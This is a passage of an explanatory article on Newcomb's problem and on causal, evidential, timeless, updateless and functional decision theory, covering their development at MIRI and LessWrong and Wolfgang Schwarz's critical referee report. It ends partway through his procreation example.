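# How philosophers and the Center on Long-Term Risk received functional decision theory

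## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it knows what it wants but not how things will turn out. Philosophers have argued for decades over two versions, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which agree about almost every ordinary choice but disagree about a small group of unusual ones. Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival, which holds that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its own decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Academic philosophers' comments on it have been mostly critical. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR),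 a group that studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, have worked on related questions about cooperation and threats.

The arguments start from a few thought experiments, of which Newcomb's problem is the best known.

### The two boxes

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) credits a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick with introducing Newcomb's problem to philosophers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would one-box. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and nothing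 the agent does can change what is in the opaque box.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than one-boxing. But with a predictor this good, agents nearly always end up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, and between those two, one-boxing yields $999,000 more. EDT and CDT disagree about which comparison should guide the choice.

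Both theories tell the agent to maximise expected value: take each way the world might be, multiply the value of the result by a probability, and add up. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes the two rules so that they differ in a single place. Let *a* be an act, *s* a possible state of the world, and V(*a*, *s*) the value to the agent of doing *a* in that state. Summing over all the states,

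EDT(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

CDT(*a*) = Σ P(*s* ‖ *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

The single bar marks an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of *s* given that the agent does *a*. The double bar marks the probability that *s* would hold if she were to do *a*. EDT therefore treats her act as evidence about the world, while CDT counts only what the act would cause. The two theories usually agree. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause, just as a street full of umbrellas is evidence of rain but does not cause it.

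In Newcomb's problem the act is a very good sign of what is in the opaque box. Given that the agent one-boxes, the box is 99% likely to be full; given that she two-boxes, it is 99% likely to be empty. So EDT gives:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

For CDT, write *q* for the agent's probability that the box is full. Since her choice has no effect on the contents, the same *q* belongs in both lines:

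- One-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, and the agent never needs to work out what *q* is.

EDT does not need a predictor that is 99% accurate to favour one-boxing. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever way the agent chooses, EDT favours one-boxing whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the $1,000 the agent gives up is so small beside $1,000,000. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time before EDT recommended leaving it behind.

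### Why neither side gives way

The case for taking both boxes is intuitive. Suppose a friend of the agent can see into the opaque box but may not tell her what is there. The essay *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* points out that the friend would want her to take both boxes whatever he saw. Since he knows more than she does, and she can work out his advice without hearing it, it seems she should take both.

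One-boxers reply with an argument commonly called "Why ain'cha rich?" If many agents of each kind face the problem, nearly all the one-boxers leave as millionaires and nearly all the two-boxers leave with $1,000. One-boxers think this counts against any theory that recommends two-boxing, because a theory of rational choice should tell people how to get what they want.

Causal decision theorists generally concede that one-boxers end up richer, but deny that this proves one-boxing is rational. They reply that two-boxers faced worse options from the start, because the predictor punishes people for being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can be rigged this way. In their example, a predictor pays only agents who always choose the option that comes first alphabetically, which would persuade nobody to start choosing that way. But they think Newcomb's problem is different because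 the payout depends on the agent's predicted decision, however the agent reaches it, so anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million.

That distinction is fair, but a causal decision theorist can accept it and still hold that by the time the agent chooses, she can no longer do anything about being predictable. The dispute is over whether a theory of choice should be judged by how its followers fare overall or only by the act it recommends in the situation at hand. The same disagreement underlies most of what philosophers have since written about FDT.

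### The copy and the lesion

In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two people separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the version relevant here, the agent plays against an exact psychological copy of herself. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The two cannot communicate, but each knows that the other reasons just as she does.

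CDT recommends defecting, because the copy's choice is causally independent of the agent's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. Two followers of CDT therefore defect and get $1,000 each. EDT recommends cooperating, because if the agent learned that she had cooperated, she could infer that her copy had almost certainly cooperated too. The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem with the copy in place of the predictor, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

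The copy also makes the puzzle seem less artificial. According to *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, people are all, to a slight degree, predictors of one another, since a person who sees herself cooperate should become a little more confident that others will too. Spencer, reviewing the essay collection *Newcomb's Problem*, suggests that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy and first-past-the-post elections. It is less clear how often EDT and CDT would disagree outside philosophy, because that depends on how strong such correlations are and how much the agent stands to lose by cooperating.

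Followers of EDT have ended up richer so far, but the usual case against the theory is the Smoking Lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Of the people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer, whether or not they smoke. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

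Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. Then a smoker's chance of cancer is about 89%, and a non-smoker's about 11%. If these figures are taken at face value, EDT values smoking at $109,000 and abstaining at $892,000, so it recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because it adds $1,000 whether or not the agent has the lesion. Most people side with CDT here, since abstaining seems to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid *evidence* of a disease without preventing the disease.

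Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can notice that desire (the "tickle") before she decides. The desire already gives her whatever evidence there is about the lesion, so smoking adds none, and EDT permits her to smoke. One can object that the desire might be too faint to notice. *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology* answers that an agent who decides by thinking about decision theory is unlike the smokers in the statistics, who mostly follow their inclinations, so her choice is poor evidence about her lesion anyway. If the lesion instead affects how people reason about decision theory, the case becomes Newcomb's problem again, with a gene as the predictor, and abstaining no longer looks so silly.

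This seems a good reply to the Smoking Lesion, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence can produce a version of EDT that recommends two-boxing as well as smoking. That version lacks the recommendation to one-box that made EDT attractive to one-boxers.

| | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Smoking Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
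| EDT (standard version) | Take one box | Cooperate | Abstain |

Many people would like to take one box and also smoke. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent can consistently do both. In both problems, something the agent's act cannot affect determines whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she then chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. If refusing the $1,000 is foolish in one problem, it should be foolish in the other.

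Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that the two cases differ. Before the predictor makes the forecast, a follower of CDT would willingly make a binding promise to one-box, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would refuse to make a binding promise not to smoke, because it could not affect whether she has a lesion. So even CDT implies that the predictor, unlike the lesion, responds to what sort of chooser she is. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and reply that a promise made after the forecast is too late to affect it. FDT is meant to give the chooser the benefit of the promise without her having to make it.

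### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers around the world about Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39.0% of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards two-boxing, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and 30.8% gave some other answer, such as being undecided. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) Another 714, two-fifths of everyone who took the survey, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Two-boxing was therefore the most common answer, but only a minority of the philosophers surveyed chose it.

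The preference for two-boxing is much stronger among specialists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks the answers down by field, reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favored two boxes and 21% favored one. The post was written by a convinced one-boxer who calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". The sample is small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise. Anyone who sends a journal a theory that recommends one-boxing should expect most expert readers to think it gets the central example wrong.

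A person's choice of boxes does not show which theory they hold, either. When the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, he noticed that few of the one-boxers were evidential decision theorists. Many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasoning would also support taking one box when both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends two-boxing in that case, since an agent who can see the money learns nothing about it from her choice. The students argued from the value of being committed to one-boxing, which is closer to FDT than to either standard theory.

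### MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, it set out to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, turned within a few years to the problem of making such systems share human values, and now campaigns for a halt to AI development until someone has solved that problem. Its interest in decision theory belongs to the second of these periods. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) listed idealised decision-making among four topics they wanted to understand formally before anyone built a highly capable system, much as programmers needed the idea of a game tree before they could write good chess programs.

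CLR, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, looks for ways to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, especially suffering that advanced AI might cause. Its researchers came to decision theory largely through questions about cooperation and conflict. Powerful agents that can predict one another, or that reason alike, might bargain or make threats, and which they do could depend on whether they treat their own choices as evidence about others' choices.

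## Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory: how each works

FDT grew out of arguments on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. By that summer he was referring there to his own unpublished theory, timeless decision theory (TDT). Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum, had little hope that Yudkowsky would publish it soon and put together an alternative, partly from existing ideas. Dai published this proposal, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), in August 2009. Yudkowsky's paper on TDT followed in 2010, and the paper on FDT in 2017.

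### Dai: choosing without updating

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm can read its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. To compare two possible outputs, Y and Z, it works out what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than Z. Any program that runs S on X would then receive Y, and so would any program that runs different code that always gives the same answers as S.

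Dai treats the physical universe as a program, with S running somewhere inside it. If the agent does not know which universe it is in, it assigns a probability to each candidate program. It returns the output that makes those programs turn out best by its preferences. In Newcomb's problem, S (or something equivalent to it) runs both in the agent's head and in the predictor's forecast, so the agent picks one output for both.

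The theory is *updateless* because Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities when it receives an input. It uses the input only to identify which of the many runs of S it is now choosing an output for. An ordinary agent would instead rule out the possibilities that conflict with the input and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

Counterfactual mugging shows what difference this makes. Vladimir Nesov introduced the puzzle in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads. Should she pay?

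Dai writes the puzzle as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who pays ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent who refuses has $100 either way. So UDT recommends paying, and would still do so if the predictor were right only 51% of the time. An agent who has updated on seeing heads is choosing between keeping $100 and losing it, so CDT and EDT recommend refusing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of either theory would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

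Paying on heads is the *ex ante* optimal policy here, meaning it has the highest expected value before the agent learns which situation she is in. A follower of UDT sticks to that policy even after learning that she is in the situation where it costs her $100. This is odd, since she knows as she pays that she will get nothing for it.

An agent that never updates can still respond to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored on accuracy. It does not revise its beliefs about the urn, but its best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn. An agent that updated would give the same answers. The two approaches typically differ when what an agent would do in one situation affects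 how it fares in another.

Dai's first version had a flaw, which he corrected in February 2010: it chose an output only for the input it had actually received. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the inputs "1" and "2", and both win a prize only if they give different answers. No answer to "1" is better than any other until the agent has settled how to answer "2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a procedure that avoids this. Before looking at any input, the agent considers every function *f* from possible inputs to outputs and calculates

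EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is a possible history, U(*E*) is its value to the agent, and M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent implements *f*. The agent first picks the best function, then looks up what that function prescribes for X.

In Dai's theory, the agent uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge what would follow from each possible output. Dai did not claim to know how to write such a subroutine, so much of the theory was left unfinished.

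### Yudkowsky: the decision as a computation

Yudkowsky replied within a week in a forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The post summarized his theory in one sentence: an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the abstract computation it is running. The full version came out the next year.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, began by arguing that the diagrams statisticians use to represent cause and effect leave something out. Suppose that two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. Someone who has inspected both down to the last transistor knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 but has not worked out which, so she gives each calculator a 50% chance of showing 669,186. The chance that both show 669,186 is also 50%, because they are doing the same calculation. A standard causal diagram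 implies 25%, because once she knows the complete physical state of both machines, nothing in the diagram connects their outputs. Yudkowsky therefore added a node for the answer, with arrows leading to both screens.

He then treats the agent's own decision in the same way. In his version of Newcomb's problem, Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer. The experimenters copy him at 7 a.m., run the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fill the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. A single node stands for the output of the computation that Andy and his copy both run. If Andy supposes that this computation outputs "one box", he must also suppose that the copy took one box and that the opaque box is full. Everything that does not depend on the node stays the same. A follower of TDT works out how good the world would be for each possible output and returns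 the output that leads to the best world.

The theory is meant as a repair to CDT, and Yudkowsky's most persuasive argument for it is about consistency. Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches a thousand people play and correctly predicts that one-boxers will find the box full. When his own turn comes, he treats the forecast, and so the contents of the box, as independent of his choice. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case. He also gives the causal decision theorist's answer, which is that the proper way to find out what an act would bring about is to imagine an outside force, unknown to the predictor, pressing the button. If that force made Bob take only the opaque box, he would get nothing. Yudkowsky concedes that no experiment can settle the matter, because the theories disagree about the consequences of acts that the agent does not perform.

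The same diagrams show why a follower of TDT would smoke in the Smoking Lesion. Yudkowsky uses an equivalent case, in which chewing gum protects people against throat abscesses, but a gene makes its carriers both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. The gene may affect which computation a person runs, but whether she has the gene does not depend on what the computation outputs. So an agent who supposes that her computation outputs "chew" calculates the same chance of having the gene as if it output "don't chew", and a lower chance of dying.

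A predictor can forecast Andy's choice without running an exact copy of his reasoning. It might find a short cut, as the young Gauss is said to have done when he summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the short cut provably gives the same answer as Andy's reasoning, one node can represent both. If it is only very reliable, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast, a solution he calls "somewhat ad-hoc".

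An agent following TDT chooses the best action given what it now knows. It lacks UDT's main innovation, which is to choose a single strategy covering every possible state of knowledge. In counterfactual mugging, the TDT agent therefore keeps the $100 once it knows that the coin has landed heads.

### Functional decision theory

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT and a successor to TDT. FDT uses diagrams much like Yudkowsky's but treats observations much as Dai did.

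Its central idea is *subjunctive dependence*, which Yudkowsky and Soares also explain with calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different designs, are adding 6,288 and 1,048. Anyone who sees 7,336 on one can be fairly sure the other shows it too, although neither affects the other. Both calculators subjunctively depend on the same function, so if the sum had a different answer, both would show something different.

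Causal dependence is a special case of this. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. Coincidence does not count as dependence. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the forecast in Newcomb's problem is related to the agent's choice as one calculator's answer is to the other's, while cancer in the Smoking Lesion is related to smoking only as one calculator's colour is to the other's.

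Here are the rules for CDT and FDT in their notation, slightly simplified:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

E(V) is the expected value of the outcome, *P* is the agent's probability distribution, and *x* is what she has observed. *G* is a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The "do" operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

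The expression FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) inside the brackets names a variable in the agent's model, which stands for whatever her decision function outputs given those beliefs and that observation. She can reason about the variable without knowing its value, as someone can reason about the answer to 678 × 987 before doing the sum.

CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act, while FDT intervenes on the output of the function that produces the act. CDT also conditions on the observation *x*. In FDT, *x* appears only in the name of the variable intervened on, so a different observation means a different variable.

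Yudkowsky and Soares call their follower of FDT Fiona. In Newcomb's problem, where she observes nothing relevant before choosing, her calculation goes like this:

1. She draws a graph with a node for the output of her decision function. Arrows lead from it to her act and to the predictor's forecast. Another arrow leads from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box, and those contents together with her act fix her winnings.
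2. She sets the node to "one-box". Her act changes to match, and so does the forecast, with 99% reliability. The box is therefore full with probability 0.99, and the expected value is $990,000.
3. She sets the node to "two-box". Now the box is full with probability only 0.01, and the expected value is $11,000.
4. She outputs "one-box", since $990,000 is more than $11,000.

These figures match EDT's, but they come from an intervention, as in CDT. A follower of CDT would instead set the node for her act. The forecast is not downstream of that node, so she would take both boxes.

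If Fiona knows that she is a one-boxer, she will be 99% sure that the box is full, which seems to give her a reason to change her mind and take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she would then have to imagine her function giving a different output, in which case the forecast changes too and the box is probably empty. She refuses to imagine her decision changing while a good forecast of it stays the same, but she does not believe that her choice sends a signal back in time.

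In the Smoking Lesion, no arrow leads from the output of Fiona's function to the cancer, so she smokes. But the tickle defence lets an EDT agent smoke too, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is so confused that philosophers should abandon it. They prefer to separate FDT from EDT with a case called XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She receives a letter from an honest predictor, who has found out whether the rumour is true and sends the letter if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay.

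Once the agent has the letter, paying would be excellent news, because it would mean that the house has no termites. EDT therefore recommends paying, however well the agent knows her own desires. Fiona reasons that if her function outputs "pay" when she gets the letter, the letter will come only when the house has no termites, but termites will be no less likely. She would lose $1,000 each time the letter came and gain nothing, so she refuses. A follower of CDT also refuses, because paying cannot get rid of termites.

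This is a better case against EDT than the Smoking Lesion, though it may count more against updating than against EDT itself. Before any letter arrives, a plan to pay is no evidence about termites, so a follower of EDT who chose a policy then and stuck to it would also refuse to pay.

### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In every case so far, FDT recommends the same action as either CDT or EDT. It differs from both when what the agent observes depends on a prediction of what she would do after observing it.

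In Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once the agent has reached the city, should she pay?

CDT implies that she should not pay, because paying would gain her nothing. EDT implies the same, because she is already safe, and learning that she had paid would only tell her that she was $1,000 poorer. Followers of either theory who know this about themselves cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert.

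Fiona considers what her function outputs when she is in the city. The driver will very probably have believed her if it outputs "pay" and left her behind if it outputs "refuse". Assuming that the driver misjudges 1% of honest promises and 1% of dishonest ones, the expected cost of "pay" is $10,990 and that of "refuse" is $990,000, so Fiona pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of Newcomb's problem, which they take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the agent sees that both are full. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

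| Theory | Value of leaving the $1,000 | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $990,010 | $11,000 |

An agent following CDT or EDT conditions on the box being full before comparing the options. This rules out every possibility in which the box is empty, so the agent only has to decide whether to add $1,000 to $1,000,000.

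Fiona's graph has one node for what her function outputs when she sees a full box and another for what it outputs when she sees an empty one. The forecast determines which node controls her act. Because she sees the money, she intervenes on the "full" node, but her comparison still includes the possibility of an empty box. If she sets that node to "two-box", the forecast changes too, and in the situation she is imagining she is very probably looking at an empty box. If *q* is the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, leaving the $1,000 is worth $990,000 + $10*q*, and taking both boxes is worth $10,010 + $990*q*. The figures in the table assume that *q* is 1, since an agent who sees an empty box has no reason to leave the $1,000.

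Most people, including some philosophers who would pay the driver, think it rational to take both boxes here. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this inconsistency to how the stories are told, and conclude that the intuition for two-boxing deserves little trust. Someone who thinks it irrational to leave $1,000 in plain view could instead resolve the inconsistency by saying that paying the driver, who has saved the agent's life, is decent but not in the agent's interest. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that the hitchhiker case has moral overtones.

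Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from precommitment. With enough notice, followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 behind, and they think that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to perform it without being bound. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box is full. It seems strange for a rational agent to pay to avoid free information. But some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that the rational act at the time may conflict with the one it would have been rational to plan.

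Fiona's policies depend on the odds. In another of the paper's cases, a blackmailer has a computer program that will publish information costing the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once the program is running, CDT and EDT recommend paying. Fiona refuses, because agents who refuse seldom get blackmailed. If the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs an average of $1,000,000 times the error rate. Fiona therefore refuses if the rate is below 0.1% and pays if it is higher.

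The formula for FDT picks an output for one observation at a time, as Dai's first version of UDT did. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that picks a whole policy, like his second. They left it out to keep the explanation simple, because as far as they could tell the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

### Rules for artificial agents, and an unsolved problem

MIRI wanted an account of ideal decision-making that an advanced AI system could approximate. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that the standard versions of CDT and EDT cannot provide one. They recommend work on choosing policies and on reasoning about what would follow if an algorithm had a different output.

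Newcomb's problem is also less far-fetched for software than for people. Programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect programmers to act on predictions of what their systems will do. A program that followed CDT and could rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future problems, so its designer could not count on it to keep CDT.

FDT's intended use in designing machines helps explain why the judgements behind it can seem natural to the people who developed it and perverse to others. A designer has to choose a rule before knowing which situations the machine will face, so she has good reason to care how the rule performs across all of them. A person looking at two full boxes already knows which situation she is in, so she may see no reason to care how the rule performs elsewhere.

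Nobody can yet program FDT in full, because Fiona's calculation relied on a graph that someone had already drawn for her. Yudkowsky and Soares considered replacing the graph with an operation that would take any mathematical statement and describe the world as it would be if the statement were true. For example, it might give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define such an operation. A function has only one output for a given input, so supposing that it had a different one means supposing something impossible, such as that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. A conditional that starts from an impossible supposition is called a *counterpossible*, and philosophers do not agree on how to evaluate one.

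Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Fiona cannot avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function, because the predictor is forecasting the function she really uses. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as though her actual function behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. The comparison is only partly reassuring. A mathematician who supposes a conjecture is false usually does not know whether it is, whereas Fiona can be almost certain she will one-box while she is still working out what would happen if she did not.

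Pearl explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment. Nobody had done the same for subjunctive dependence in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced their work, likewise says that the problem of how best to formalize such reasoning "remains unsolved". Soares and Levinstein add that a complete version of FDT would need a notion of similarity between algorithms.

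The missing account matters little in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the forecast tracks the agent's decision, but it matters more when agents merely resemble one another. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each spend $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. They expect followers of FDT to vote, because each knows that the others will reason as she does. But the variable in FDT's formula is specific to one agent's beliefs, and the ten voters' beliefs will differ somewhat. The formula does not specify how alike two voters must be before one may suppose that the other's vote would change with her own.

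## The rejected paper: Wolfgang Schwarz's referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted a paper on FDT to a philosophy journal, which Wolfgang Schwarz does not name in his account. Schwarz, who works on decision theory and favours two-boxing, refereed the paper. In a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*, he wrote that it had already gone through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. He recommended that the journal allow resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which he found understandable.

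Schwarz does not normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia. He wanted to explain why their theory had made so little headway among philosophers and, as a separate matter, why he thinks it is wrong. He did not consider his disagreement a reason to reject the paper, since the arguments in published papers rarely convince him either.

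### Blackmail

In Schwarz's main example, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. If she blackmails him and he exposes her, his secret comes out too and both of them suffer. Paying hurts Donald less, and Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If she expected him to expose her, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists usually hold that Donald would be better off if he were irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares think that refusing to pay is rational.

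To show how strange this is, Schwarz lowers the price to $1, which the agent has to pay only once to escape ruin. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people react, but not infallible. The agent is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Under FDT, she should still refuse, because blackmailers seldom bother people who refuse. Schwarz calls this advice "insane" and asks how that reason is relevant to someone who already faces a blackmailer and can no longer choose not to.

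In this example, FDT recommends refusing only if the predictor is extremely accurate. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's own blackmail case, FDT recommends refusing a $1,000 demand when the predictor's error rate is at most one in a thousand. For a $1 demand, that limit falls to one in a million. If the blackmailer were right only 99% of the time, a follower of FDT would pay the dollar, just as Schwarz would.

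When a commenter made a similar point in 2022, Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he replied that FDT will still recommend refusing to pay some highly reliable blackmailer, which is all his objection requires. According to FDT, anyone who meets that blackmailer on the rare occasion when she is wrong must accept ruin to save $1.

Some readers thought the example contradicted itself. In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter argued that nobody would ever try to blackmail a follower of FDT, so the situation could never arise. That would be true if the blackmailer were infallible, but Schwarz's can make mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares extend their advice to imperfect predictors, so Fiona may refuse even when she knows the blackmailer has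 misjudged her.

A LessWrong user called dxu gave a more interesting reply. Schwarz assumes that how a person got into a situation is irrelevant to what she should do in it, and dxu thinks this is natural but false. A predictor might give someone $500 if it forecasts that she would beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Whether she gets the money then depends on a game that nobody plays. In the same way, dxu argues, the person facing the blackmailer may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, and that version's response determines whether the blackmailer threatens the real agent. If she refuses, she is very probably the hypothetical version, and her refusal has protected the real agent.

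Another participant in the LessWrong thread saw two ways to read this. The first is that a blackmailer creates a conscious simulation of the agent by predicting her, so she cannot tell whether she is the simulation. This claim about consciousness is contentious, and if it were true, CDT could also recommend refusing, because a simulation's refusal would cause the blackmailer to leave the real person alone. The second is that the agent should be unsure whether she exists at all, which is hard to make sense of.

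Schwarz answered in 2020 that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He accepted that he was assuming the past is generally irrelevant to which choice is right, but found no argument against the assumption in dxu's comment or in the paper. The chess example shows that a payoff can depend on what someone would do in a situation that never arises, which a causal decision theorist can accept. It doesn't count against Schwarz's assumption, because it doesn't show that someone who *is* in the situation should choose for the sake of the people who are not.

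Schwarz doesn't claim to have refuted FDT this way. He says neither side can prove its verdict on Blackmail from premises the other would accept. He also doesn't think counting winnings would help, because a person facing a blackmailer does better by following CDT, while a follower of FDT is less likely to face one in the first place. He prefers to compare how the theories do in a given problem, regardless of how the agent got into it, but admits he can't prove this is the better test.

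A reader of the blog suspected that the large prize in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem makes leaving the $1,000 seem more sensible than it is. He proposed a case with smaller sums, which Schwarz then refined. On Monday Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that she gave him $20 only because she had worked out that FDT would require him to return the $9, and that she would otherwise have given him $10. Under FDT, Fred should return the $9 because the comparison is between ending up with $11 and ending up with $10, even though he already has the $20 and Alice cannot take any of it back.

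### Procreation

Schwarz thinks FDT gives even stranger advice when other people may also run the agent's decision function. In his example, a person is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her life miserable, but she also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, there is a significant chance that she would never have been born. She would much rather have a miserable life than none, so FDT tells her to have the child.

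Schwarz gives no figures, but suppose she values a childless life at 100, a miserable life as a parent at 80, and never existing at 0, and that there is a 50% chance her father followed FDT in the same situation.

| Her choice | Value according to CDT | Value according to FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 80 | 80 |
| Stay childless | 100 | 50 |

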